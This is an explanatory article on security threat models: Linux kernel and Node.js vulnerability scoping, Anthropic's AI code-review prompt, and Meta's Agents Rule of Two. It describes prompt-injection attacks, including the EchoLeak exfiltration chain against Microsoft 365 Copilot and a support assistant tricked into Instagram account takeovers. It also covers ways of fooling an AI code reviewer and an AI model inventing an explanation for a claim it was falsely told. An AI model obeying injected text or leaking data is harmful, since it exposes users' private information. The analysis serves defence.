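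Obenour proposed sending USB reports to the Android and Chrome OS security teams, who would fix them sooner. Tarreau preferred that such teams become co-maintainers of the code they care about. In his experience, patches written in private rarely survive the maintainer's review, and ordinary bugs are handled faster than security bugs because reporters do not hold back information or save it for a conference talk. He accepted that there could be valid reasons to disagree about trusting hardware, but said the document described the current situation. Obenour called this fair and asked for a written procedure for people who want to change it.

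By the end they mostly disagreed about who should do the work. Obenour's examples show that the attack is real, which is a problem for the version of the threat model that Torvalds merged. In that version, Tarreau had listed fake USB devices under "Out of production use", alongside attacks that work only in a silent laboratory.

### Changes since May

The developers have since moved fake USB devices into the class for non-conforming devices and media. Their reason is now that driver authors write to a specification, and a device that violates it can make the driver misbehave. This reason holds even if attackers use such devices every day. The class also covers devices that report values outside their documented ranges.

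Crafted filesystem images had their own class in May but are now in the same class. In May, Tarreau wrote that bugs involving these images are "generally" not security bugs, because the kernel assumes that the administrator controls the storage. The current text drops "generally" and makes administrators responsible for the media they mount. Both versions make an exception for filesystem drivers documented as hardened against hostile input, and the current one extends it to any driver documented that way. An auditor who wants to report a crash from a fake device should therefore read the driver's documentation first.

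A smaller change followed another of Safin's objections. The May text gave a log file as an example of something ordinary users could safely read, but the file's permissions did not allow them to read it. The current text names a different file. The developers have also replaced "security bug" with "vulnerability" throughout the list of exclusions.

The kernel developers also revised the reporting rules, most recently in a batch of 14 patches in November. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that first-time reporters must now send one report and wait for someone to approve it before sending more. They must also answer questions within seven days, or the developers will probably drop the report. Anyone who finds a bug with AI help must treat it as public from the start, because several researchers often find the same bug within a day. The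 reporter posts the fix openly but sends the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, only to the maintainers. This rule concerns secrecy, so it applies even to serious vulnerabilities.

The threat model can only help reporters who read it. According to Rudra, Tarreau found that a fair number still had not read the guide in November, perhaps because two other documents gave the security list's address without the rules. The batch removed both references. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds thinks the worst of the flood may be over. It would be hard to credit the threat model for that, since researchers may be running out of easy bugs.

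Other kernel developers have copied the approach. In July, Salaün (2026, *landlock*) proposed a threat model for Landlock, a part of the kernel that lets programs restrict their own access. Reporters kept sending invalid findings because the rules were scattered across old messages. Salaün wanted reporters to be able to classify an issue without asking a maintainer.

### A number for nearly every fix

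The kernel developers are much less selective when they assign CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. They have assigned these numbers for their own code since February 2024. Their documentation explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often unclear when someone fixes it, so the team errs on the side of assigning a number. Users have to work out whether a number matters to them, because the team does not know which parts of the kernel they use or who has access to their machines.

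Some CVE numbers cover bugs that the threat model now excludes. openEuler's *OESA-2026-1863* (2026), a security notice from a Linux distribution, includes CVE-2025-68315, for a fix that makes a filesystem check for corrupted data on the disk. openEuler's *OESA-2026-3157* (2026) lists another filesystem fix as a vulnerability. Someone had mounted a heavily fuzzed image, one deliberately scrambled by a testing tool, and received warnings when unmounting it. CVE-2025-68315 predates the threat model. The current threat model does not mention CVE numbers, so it does not show whether such a fix would receive one today.

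Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* gives about 500 vulnerabilities per release for much of the Linux 6 series, over 1,000 for Linux 7.0 and over 1,500 for 7.2. It attributes the rise mainly to people searching the code with AI tools, not to worse code. The searches also produce a great deal of minor work. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." He estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of the 648 patches his team handled for one release, all of them low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications.

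Distributors and corporate security teams then have to process the numbers. They have complained since 2024 that they must provide an answer for each one to satisfy customers and compliance rules, even if the bug could not affect the product. Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for the Linux Kernel* (2026) lists 203 vulnerabilities covered by a single June update from the distributor SUSE. This commercial database rated 80% of them low and 2% high. An administrator who knows only that all 203 have numbers cannot tell which four or so are most urgent.

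The two practices conflict less than they appear to, because the threat model mostly settles how developers handle a report before there is a fix, whereas a CVE number alerts users once the fix exists. Whoever assigns the number cannot know which users automatically mount strangers' disks, and the filesystem fixes may be urgent for those users, so there is a case for numbering them. But the developers' reasoning applies to nearly every kernel bug, so having a number is little indication of danger, just as labelling all 200 findings untrusted did not help the auditor. Distributors end up deciding for each product which bugs to treat as security bugs.

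### Node.js and the code it runs

The Node.js maintainers organise their threat model by who or what supplies the input. Their list of what Node.js does not trust includes the contents of opened files, incoming network data that Node.js processes before passing it to the application, and people who can get at data that Node.js is protecting, such as someone holding an encrypted file. The maintainers count a bug as a vulnerability if an attacker can use one of these to expose protected data or stop the program.

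The Node.js maintainers trust everything else, including the operating system, the developers who use Node.js and anyone connected to its debugger. Because they trust the code that Node.js runs, they also trust the input that this code passes to Node.js. Suppose a web application receives text from a stranger and passes it to JSON.parse, a standard function that turns text into data. The maintainers consider the application responsible for checking that text.

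The kernel developers promise to keep users apart, so they must treat each user's programs as possibly hostile. Suppose a student on a shared university server runs a JavaScript program with Node.js, and the program reads another student's private files. The Node.js maintainers would not count this as a vulnerability, because Node.js did what its user asked. If the program got past the file permissions through a bug in the kernel, the kernel developers would count it as one.

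The two projects also handle unlisted cases differently. A kernel bug that breaks one of the promises is a vulnerability unless it falls into an excluded class, and reporters in doubt should write to the security team. Node.js trusts any source of input not on its untrusted list. This makes most findings quick to classify, but if the maintainers add a feature that reads from a new source and forget to update the list, that source is trusted by default. The Node.js rule about undocumented configuration files covers one form of this mistake.

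## Anthropic's code review prompt: telling an AI auditor what to trust

In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, added a security reviewer to Claude Code, its agent for writing software. According to Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025), developers can type /security-review before submitting their work, or have GitHub run the review whenever someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project). Anthropic's *Commands* still lists /security-review as a Claude Code command.

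Anthropic has published the command's full prompt as *security-review.md*. The kernel developers also expected AI tools to read their threat model, but they had only one program to describe. Anthropic's prompt has to work for any project, so it applies the same assumptions about attackers to a hospital's database and a student's homework.

### From candidate to finding

The command gives the model the diff, which lists the lines the developer changed. The model then uses sub-tasks to do the work, which are separate runs of the model with their own instructions.

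In the first sub-task, the AI auditor searches the repository to find out which security libraries the project uses, how its existing code checks input, and what its threat model is. It compares the new code with these practices, then examines each changed file, tracing data from user input to sensitive operations such as database queries and shell commands. Anthropic tells it to report only flaws that the change introduces.

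The main run starts another sub-task for each candidate flaw to decide whether it is a false positive. This sub-task reads the code without running it and gives the candidate a confidence score from 1 to 10. The main run drops candidates that score below 8.

Oleksii Nikiforov, a software engineer who analysed the prompt on nikiforovall.blog (2026), approves of the separate filter because a model reviewing its own output tends to keep what it wrote. He also likes the cut-off, since comparing two numbers requires no judgement. But the cut-off is strict. It discards findings scored 7, which the prompt's own scale defines as "High confidence, likely true vulnerability". Anthropic accepts this and tells the model that it is better to miss some theoretical issues than to flood the report with false positives.

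Nikiforov calculated that the filtering instructions take up about 47% of the prompt's 10,708 characters, while only about a fifth of the prompt describes the flaws to look for. He thinks each exclusion began as a complaint about a silly finding from an earlier version. He is guessing from the text, but the guess is plausible because the list has two items numbered 16.

### The attacker in the filter

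The filter contains 18 exclusions and 12 "precedents". Most of the exclusions rule out a kind of flaw, such as denial of service, no matter who can cause it. Several precedents concern who can write the input. Anthropic tells the filter to trust environment variables and command-line flags, which are set by whoever starts a program, and to reject as invalid any attack that relies on controlling an environment variable. To count, a flaw in a shell script needs a very specific attack path that begins with untrusted input, and a flaw in a workflow file, which tells GitHub what to run automatically, also needs a specific attack path. Code in the user's browser is untrusted, so the server must check whatever that code sends.

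Together, these rules imply an attacker who can send data to a running program but cannot control how it starts. That is a reasonable default, and close to CodeQL's practice of following only network traffic. But the prompt doesn't describe this attacker in one place, so users have to work it out from the rules.

Suppose a developer at an online photo shop adds a function that makes thumbnails. The function builds a shell command by joining the name of an image-resizing program to the name of an output folder, without checking the folder name. Anyone who can choose the folder name can include a second command in it, and the server will run that command too.

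In one version of the code, the folder name comes from an environment variable. The first sub-task may well flag the function, because command injection is on its list. The filter then traces the name to the environment variable, applies the precedent and gives a score of perhaps 2, so the main run drops the finding. The capability test also excludes it, since anyone who can set variables on the shop's server can normally run commands there anyway.

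In another version, the line that builds the command is the same, but the folder name comes from a field in the upload form. No exclusion or precedent applies. The filter can identify the faulty line and describe the whole attack, in which a stranger submits a form and the server runs the stranger's command. It gives a score of perhaps 9, and the developer sees a high-severity finding.

The rule works less well if the web application copies the folder name from the form into an environment variable and then starts a shell script to make the thumbnails. A stranger still chooses the name, but a filter that begins with the script will find an environment variable in a shell script, and Anthropic has told it to be sceptical of both. A careful run might trace the value back to the form, but it would then have to disregard the rule that attacks relying on environment variables are invalid. CGI,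 an old standard for running programs on web servers, does something similar by passing the headers of each request to the program in environment variables.

### Rules that suit only some projects

The exclusion for denial of service removes both the stranger's and the administrator's versions of the parser crash described earlier. The Node.js and kernel developers both count some such crashes as vulnerabilities. A team that deals with overload separately may not mind losing these findings, but there can be many. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports 265 confirmed security flaws in one production program, of which 33, about one in eight, involved denial of service or exhausted resources.

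The prompt also excludes memory-safety flaws in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent them, on the grounds that they are impossible. But programmers can bypass some of Rust's protections in sections marked "unsafe". *Use Claude Security*, Anthropic's guide to a newer product, lists unsafe Rust as one place where memory flaws occur.

For agents, the most doubtful exclusion is "Including user-controlled content in AI system prompts is not a vulnerability." Suppose the photo shop has a chat page that puts the customer's name into the system prompt so the model can greet them. A customer who types instructions instead of a name can change the replies they receive, but they could probably do much the same by sending a message. If the model can only reply with text, the exclusion is sensible.

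Suppose the shop's employees use an agent that can issue refunds, and a developer adds each customer's delivery note to the agent's system prompt. A customer could write a note telling the agent to refund their order, and the agent might do so when an employee next asks about that order. This finding passes the capability test because the customer could not issue refunds before, but the filter would still reject it.

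The exclusion covers the new line that adds the delivery note, even though that line gives the customer a way to use the refund tool. One defense of the exclusion is that the flaw is in the tool, which should require an employee's approval, and that the reviewer could report this as an authorization problem. But the tool may have been there for months, and Anthropic tells the reviewer not to comment on existing security concerns.

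Teams can change these rules by editing a copy of the prompt or giving the GitHub version their own filtering instructions. Anthropic's *Automated security reviews in Claude Code* recommends considering adjustments to suit the codebase. Describing the threat model in the project's documentation may not be enough. The first sub-task looks for the threat model, but the prompt tells the main run to give later sub-tasks only the filtering rules. If a document warns that strangers can set certain environment variables, the first sub-task may use that warning to find a flaw, and a later sub-task may then filter out the finding without having read the document.

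### When the author of the code is the attacker

Checkmarx tested the command soon after its release. The company sells code scanners, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names Checkmarx among the companies whose core business a related Anthropic product could severely damage.

Checkmarx's *Bypassing Claude Code* gives the reviewer some credit. It quickly found simple flaws, and also one that conventional scanners usually struggle with, in a web application that deleted a comment before checking whether the user owned it. But it dismissed a code-injection flaw involving pandas, a library for data analysis. One pandas function evaluates a text expression, which can be written to run commands on the machine. The model suspected this and tried to confirm it with tests, but the tests used a simpler attack that did not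 work on pandas. It then rated the finding a false positive. (Anthropic tells the filter not to run commands, but an earlier part of the prompt reserves the highest confidence for flaws "tested if possible".)

In the example that Checkmarx prints, however, the developer has written the expression directly into the program. No outsider can change it, so an auditor using the capability test could also reject it as a vulnerability. But the model rejected it because it wrongly concluded that the expression could not run commands. The same mistake could lead it to miss a real vulnerability in a program that takes the expression from a web form.

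The researchers also wrote plainly dangerous code and described it in comments as a safe clean-up function and a demonstration. The model reported no vulnerabilities because it mistook the code for test material. Anthropic's filter excludes files used only for testing, but whoever writes a change also writes its comments and chooses its folder, so a hostile developer can make dangerous code look like something the filter excludes. Checkmarx acknowledges that security specialists disagree about whether a reviewer should have to catch malicious colleagues, and Anthropic's prompt does not resolve the question.

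Anthropic is clearer about outsiders. Its *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the documentation for the GitHub version, warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that blocks the review of an outside contributor's change until a maintainer has approved it. This is awkward for open-source projects, whose maintainers might especially want help with changes from strangers.

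Anthropic gives more detailed warnings for its newer scanning plugin. It says that anyone who adds text or code to a pull request's branch can steer the plugin's GitHub job, have it run that code, and make it send model requests on the owner's account. By default, the job fails on pull requests from forks (other people's copies of the project). According to nikiforovall.blog, the plugin also puts text from the repository inside labelled markers and reminds the model each time that this text is evidence, not instructions. This probably helps but does not rule out prompt injection.

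### Telling the reviewer about the project

Anthropic's later tools rely less on fixed rules. Claude Security, its hosted service, drafts a threat model from the code. The customer's team can correct the draft and add documents about how the system works. The service then uses the threat model to decide what to flag and how severe each finding is. Anthropic warns that a draft based only on code can miss how a company deploys its software and which risks it has accepted. The photo shop's team could use the threat model to explain that one of its environment variables comes from a public form.

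The plugin can also draft a threat model and, if a scan report exists, record whether the conditions for each finding hold, do not hold, or do not appear in the material it read. For the thumbnail function, the condition would be that an attacker can set the folder name. The plugin's verifiers have a similar task. Nikiforov describes three of them examining each finding, one for whether an attacker can reach the flaw, one for the damage and one for existing defences. They must reject the finding unless they can point to a real source of attacker-controlled data and a complete path from it to a dangerous operation. The plugin keeps only findings that at least two verifiers accept. This is slower than assuming that all environment variables are safe, but it handles the variable whose value comes from the form better.

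OpenAI's Codex Security also drafts a threat model that users can edit. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends listing untrusted inputs, trust boundaries, login assumptions, sensitive data, privileged actions and the areas the team wants reviewed first. Its sample describes a public service that accepts requests and file uploads and changes billing records. It shows where outside data enters but not who the attackers are or whether they have accounts. A reviewer would need to know this to apply the capability test to a flaw that only a logged-in customer can reach.

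According to OpenAI, Codex Security then tries to reproduce each likely flaw. This should remove reports of flaws that don't exist. It would not remove the crash caused by the administrator's configuration file, which anyone with access to the file can reproduce.

A threat model can also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic tells users to check the plugin's draft before saving it, because a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability from later scans. Checkmarx's *Unearned Confidence*, a later test using Claude Opus 4.6, shows context both helping and doing harm. The researcher asked the model whether two fixes to OpenEMR, a medical records program, were sufficient. The model wrongly called a fix for file uploads insufficient, partly because it treated a protective setting as optional when OpenEMR turns it on by default. It corrected itself after the researcher pointed this out. For the other fix,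 the model suggested two ways around it, one of which worked. When the researcher falsely said that the one that worked had failed, the model produced a convincing explanation of why browsers would block it.

### Measuring the effect of context

Researchers have mostly measured the effect of a different kind of context, the code surrounding a suspicious function. *VULPO* (2025) illustrates why this might matter with a flaw from the Linux kernel, in which a function uses a value without checking that it exists. Only the code of the functions it calls shows that the value may be missing. Qwen3-4B, a small model, consistently judged the function safe when given it alone, but could recognise the flaw when given the additional code.

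Giving a model more code does not always help it recognise a vulnerability. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested four inexpensive models using 509 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. They gave the models each vulnerable function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. On 237 functions tested both alone and with the functions they call, GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74% as vulnerable without the extra code and 54% with it. On another set, GPT-5 Mini fell from 88% to 77% when the researchers added the calling functions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 97% and 99%.

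Every function in this experiment was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measures missed flaws but not false positives. The GPT models' scores may have fallen partly because the models became more selective, which would be an advantage on ordinary code.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) analyzes 5,896 false positives. Of these, 861 (14.6%) arose because a tool lost part of the context that spans several functions, while 63.3% came from misclassifying particular points in the program. Showing a tool more of the surrounding code might prevent many of the 861, but it is less clear that it would help with the rest.

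Galea Curmi and Wilde measured both confirmed flaws and false reports. They had models examine about 150 files from a production program whose flaws were not public at the time, which reduced the chance that the models had memorised the answers. They classed a crash as a vulnerability if an attacker's input could cause it, and as an ordinary bug if it required a malformed internal configuration file.

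The researchers ran four models twice under each of eight conditions, four of which appear below. The minimal prompt asked for vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt added a table of flaw types and advice on avoiding false positives, much as Anthropic's does. The other two conditions extended the engineered prompt. One added hints marking attacker-controlled inputs, dangerous operations and the checks between them, and the other added such hints and a CodeQL-generated map of function calls. Each cell gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run, followed by the percentage of reports that reviewers rejected or could not confirm.

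| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and hints | Engineered prompt, hints and call map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 86.0 (8.4%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 67.0 (13.5%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 35.5 (15.7%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 18.0 (27.0%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

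All four models found more flaws with the engineered prompt than with the minimal one, and three of them also had a lower rate of false reports. This is encouraging for prompts like Anthropic's, although the experiment did not test the advice on false positives separately from the rest of the prompt. Adding the call map and hints to the engineered prompt increased the number of confirmed flaws only for Gemma, the smallest model, whose rate of false reports also rose from 20.8% to 32.9%.

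These numbers are rough. A model's count under the minimal prompt could change by a third from one run to the next. GLM-5.1 runs also cost about $71 each with the engineered prompt alone and $24 with the call map and hints added, so they may have differed in more than the context.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also checked what happens when a model filters its own findings. Their engineered-prompt results come from a wider study of 24 setups. In that study, each model re-examined its reports in a separate session, as Anthropic's filter does, but without a numerical cut-off. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and later review found that 680 of those reports were correct. Many of the 680 duplicated findings the models had kept. With duplicates removed, the models kept 3,979 confirmed findings, including ordinary bugs, and lost 455, or about one in ten. Anthropic's filter could lose more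 or fewer, since it has different rules and a stricter threshold.

The hints come closer to a stated threat model than anything else in these experiments, because they mark the inputs that an attacker controls. But the researchers' software derived them from the code, which often does not show who can write an input. The thumbnail script looks the same whether an administrator or a stranger supplied the folder name. To measure the effect of a stated threat model, researchers could run one reviewer on the same code with and without a few sentences of threat model from the system's operators. The code would need to include real bugs that fail the capability test, like the configuration-file crash.

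## Meta's Agents Rule of Two: what counts as an untrustworthy input

Anthropic's review prompt helps a model judge code that a developer has already written. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a rule for an earlier stage, when developers decide what an agent may read and do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives letters to three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
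- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state, for example by editing a file or placing an order, or communicate externally.

An agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in any one session (the life of a single context). If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start again with an empty context, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must supply another reliable check. Meta wants developers to follow the rule until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta says the rule prevents only the most serious consequences of such attacks.

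Whether an agent has property [A] depends on which inputs the developer counts as untrustworthy. Meta gives inbound emails and web content as examples of data from "unknown parties", so untrustworthy inputs do not include every input.

### Two earlier rules

Meta took the idea partly from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, collect its owner's private data and send it to the stranger. One of his examples is an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages.

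The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta added "changing state" to the third property, so its rule also covers an agent that a stranger tricks into deleting files. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this as a neat solution.

Meta's rule takes its name from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to pick no more than two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and an unsafe programming language, such as C++, in which a bug can corrupt memory. In *Chromium Docs*, published two months before Meta's post, Willison (2025) dated the rule to 2019 and noted its similarity to the trifecta.

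### An email assistant in three versions

Meta's main example is an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, looks things up in the existing inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them. The attack works because the assistant has all three properties, and Meta describes three ways to stop it.

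In the [BC] version, the assistant reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It can still search the inbox and send replies, but the spam never enters its context. The user no longer gets summaries of mail from new senders.

In the [AC] version, the assistant can read anything and send anything but has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests running it in a test environment. A hijacked assistant would have no sensitive data to leak, but it would also be of little use for email, because the user's inbox is private data.

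The [AB] version reads all the mail and searches the whole inbox. It can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An attacker can still hijack it but should not receive anything from it.

The [BC] assistant still receives inputs, and the [AB] assistant still sends email. Developers can therefore satisfy the rule by restricting a property instead of removing it, as long as the restriction blocks the attacker's path.

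An agent can also change pairs during a session. In Meta's example, the agent begins in [AC], browsing the internet, and permanently turns off communication before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because a stranger's text may still be in the context. Information-flow labels are designed to track this problem.

### If every input counts

Meta's rule forbids an agent from having all three properties but allows every other combination. If a developer reads [A] as "any input", every agent has [A], since an agent with no input has nothing to do. No agent can then have only [B] and [C], so the rule permits either [B] or [C] but not both.

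This is stricter than Meta's rule, but a developer could still follow it. Chromium's developers follow a similar rule because nearly everything a browser handles comes from strangers, so they mostly have to choose between a safe language and low privilege. A browser written in a safe language can still show web pages, but an email assistant is much less useful if it can't read the inbox or can't send email.

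If every input is labelled untrusted, no agent can have only [B] and [C]. An assistant that reads only friends' mail would need the same supervision as one that reads spam, so the rule would give the developer no incentive to filter out spam, which is a useful precaution.

A commenter called kloud moved towards this reading in an online discussion of Willison's post *New prompt injection papers*, suggesting that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could count as untrusted input because nobody knows what was in the training data. Another participant pointed to Anthropic's finding that a few hundred planted documents can teach a model to respond to a trigger word.

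The worry is reasonable, because a model with a planted trigger might misbehave while reading only its owner's notes, and the [BC] pair offers no protection against that. But the weights are the same in every session, so counting them under [A] doesn't help a developer decide which emails to let in. Planting documents in training data and emailing the user also require different access, and an attacker who has one may well lack the other. A threat model can list these as separate attackers with separate defences, since checking where a model came from helps against poisoned training data and filtering senders helps against malicious emails.

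### Friends, colleagues and forwarded text

Meta applies [A] selectively, based on who wrote the text. Chromium's developers also consider the source but require more evidence. They treat a source as trustworthy if they can prove cryptographically that the data comes from a company they trust. "Close friends" is a much looser standard, and an email assistant sees only an address, which an attacker may be able to forge. A list of friends therefore offers little protection unless the mail system verifies senders.

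Verification does not help when an attacker has stolen a friend's account, because the message does come from that account. The [BC] assistant therefore relies on no attacker controlling a listed sender's account. A team might accept that risk for a list of five people but not for five hundred.

Forwarded messages can bring strangers' text to the assistant even when nobody has broken into anything. A friend who receives a strange message may forward it and ask what it means. The friend is the sender, but a stranger wrote most of the text, and the assistant reads all of it. Replies that quote earlier messages have the same problem. To keep strangers' text out, the assistant would have to check who wrote each part of a message, or reject messages that contain anyone else's words.

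Meta's internal coding agent, another [BC] example, can change some of the company's production systems. Meta proposes filtering everything that enters the agent's context by "author-lineage" and having people review material that the filter wrongly blocks. If "lineage" means tracing text to its original author, the filter could handle forwarded text, but only if the records show where that text came from. Otherwise, an engineer who pastes a customer's bug report into an internal ticket will look like its author. A set of notes on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, calls the method very difficult for code, since most commits (saved changes to code) carry no cryptographic signature. Without a signature, whoever makes a commit can enter any name as its author.

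An intruder with a stolen employee account also gets past the filter. How much this matters depends on what the agent lets the intruder do that the account alone does not. With a junior engineer's login, the intruder may already be able to edit tickets and propose code. If the agent reads one of those tickets and changes a production system that the engineer could not touch, the intruder has gained a new capability, and the finding passes the capability test. If the agent has only that engineer's permissions, the intruder gains much less.

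Filtering by author can also class the user as untrusted. An email assistant should take orders only from the inbox's owner, but anyone can open a chat with a public help desk. According to Punto Informatico's *Un messaggio all'AI di Meta bastava per rubare account Instagram*, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over thousands of Instagram accounts, starting in February 2026. They posed as an account's owner and asked the assistant to add a new email address, and it sent a password-reset link there. This worked even on accounts with two-factor login.

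Punto Informatico calls this prompt injection, but it looks more like a missing identity check, because the assistant obeyed the person it was talking to. In Meta's terms, the chat message was an untrustworthy input, the account settings were sensitive, and the assistant could change them. A developer who assumed users are always trustworthy would have classed the assistant as [BC] and let it work unsupervised.

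### EchoLeak

In January 2025, before Meta published its rule, the security company Aim Security found a real case of all three properties in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who can email an employee but cannot log in or ask Copilot questions.

The attacker's email looks like ordinary business mail but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks about something confidential, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It then follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer, with confidential details in the image's web address. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

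Microsoft had defences at several points. A classifier scanned for injected instructions, but the researchers worded the email to avoid it. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch an outside address on request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in May 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 according to Microsoft and 7.5 according to the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers, so the evidence comes from researchers' working attack on a real product.

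Copilot could not send email by itself, so a developer who looked only at its tools could easily have missed [C] and classed it as an [AB] agent. The data escaped through the software that displayed its answers. An auditor who applies the rule has to look for every route by which data can leave, including those that nobody built as a tool.

The untrustworthy input was easier to identify because the attacker could write an email but not the employee's question or the company's files. Reddy and Gujral recommend that the model's context keep outside email separate from internal documents and the user's question. They add that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Both measures require the software to know which text came from outside.

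### Harm without private data

Meta's original diagram marked the combination of [A] and [C] as safe. Willison soon objected that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He thought an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

One of the rule's authors agreed that "safe" was wrong, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The author also explained that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] should be able to change only things that don't matter to its user's security. This answers much of the objection if developers judge correctly which systems matter.

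A hijacked agent may still harm people other than its user. Meta's example of an [AC] agent is a research assistant that fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary websites. If hijacked, it could post spam on a stranger's site without affecting anything its user cares about. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule does not cover.

### Approval that nobody reads

An agent with all three properties needs supervision, usually by a person who approves its actions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through approval requests, creating an illusion of oversight, and Meta acknowledges the same danger.

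Anthropic measured the problem in a 2026 study of 1,053 paid developers using Claude Code, which Willison describes. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow an action, would have blocked 89% of these commands. People may be less careful in a paid study than with their own files, but the difference is large.

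Meta's rule allows for "another reliable means of validation", which Meta hoped oversight agents would eventually provide. Auto mode is a candidate. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models running in auto mode. Willison still worries that an agent could install a malicious software package as a routine step before running tests. He has also reported on a 2025 study in which researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Success against a fixed set of attacks may therefore be weak evidence that a defence would stop a patient attacker.

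Developers can also require user approval less often. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) describes Google's proposal for a policy engine that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The engine might block purchases over $500 and ask the user about those between $100 and $500. It might also require approval before an agent emails outsiders if the agent has just read data from a suspicious source. The email policy works only if the engine treats some sources differently from others.

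### Agents that need all three

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the agents people most want have to read private data, understand outside material and act on both. He says pilot projects fail when developers restrict agents too tightly. He advises developers to assume that an attacker will take over the model, and to limit the damage with controls outside it, such as keeping passwords away from the agent and restricting where it can send data.

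McKerchar's assumption is about the model, not its inputs. It isn't a total threat model, because he still trusts the person who approves an action and the software that enforces the limits. An auditor can therefore ask what a hijacked model could do despite those two safeguards.

Other guidance from 2026 keeps the limit but changes where it applies. The Frontier Model Forum presents it as an option for higher-risk uses, because restricting an agent makes it less useful. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, applies it to each component of a system. One component might read outside email while another holds customer records. This separation helps only if the first component cannot pass a stranger's instructions to the second.

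A similar gap exists between sessions. Under Meta's rule, a new session counts as a fresh start, but many agents keep a memory, and hostile text saved there can return in every later session. The notes on Meta's post include the question of whether [C] covers changes to the agent's own internal state. If it does not, an agent could save a stranger's instructions in an [AB] session and follow them in a later [BC] session without reading any new mail.

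Willison generally finds it easiest to block the ways data can leave. He praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which uses fixed rules to limit ChatGPT's outgoing network requests, though hostile text can still distort its answers. A partial limit may leave a route open. In May he reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user's own inbox without approval, and that opening such a message could load images from outside sites and leak links to the user's files. Email-Bot's [AB] version could have the same weakness if it relied on trusted recipients alone.

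### Meta's own email agent

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent of this kind that can read a user's email, send messages and make purchases (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). A user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. With both permissions, Muse can have all three properties, in which case Meta's rule requires supervision.

Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email. A separate agent called Sentinel must also approve everything that Muse sends to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the traffic. Sheasha (2026) says in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. Muse cannot override Sentinel or see the user's real passwords.

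According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), users must approve every purchase but can let Muse do some other tasks without asking again. This should reduce approval fatigue. It also means that Sentinel, not the user, has to be the reliable check on those tasks.

Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in the user's email. This narrows [B] by excluding the messages that Willison's imagined attacker wanted. Meta evidently expects some attacks to still work, since Sheasha offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

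## OpenClaw: an agent built around one trusted operator

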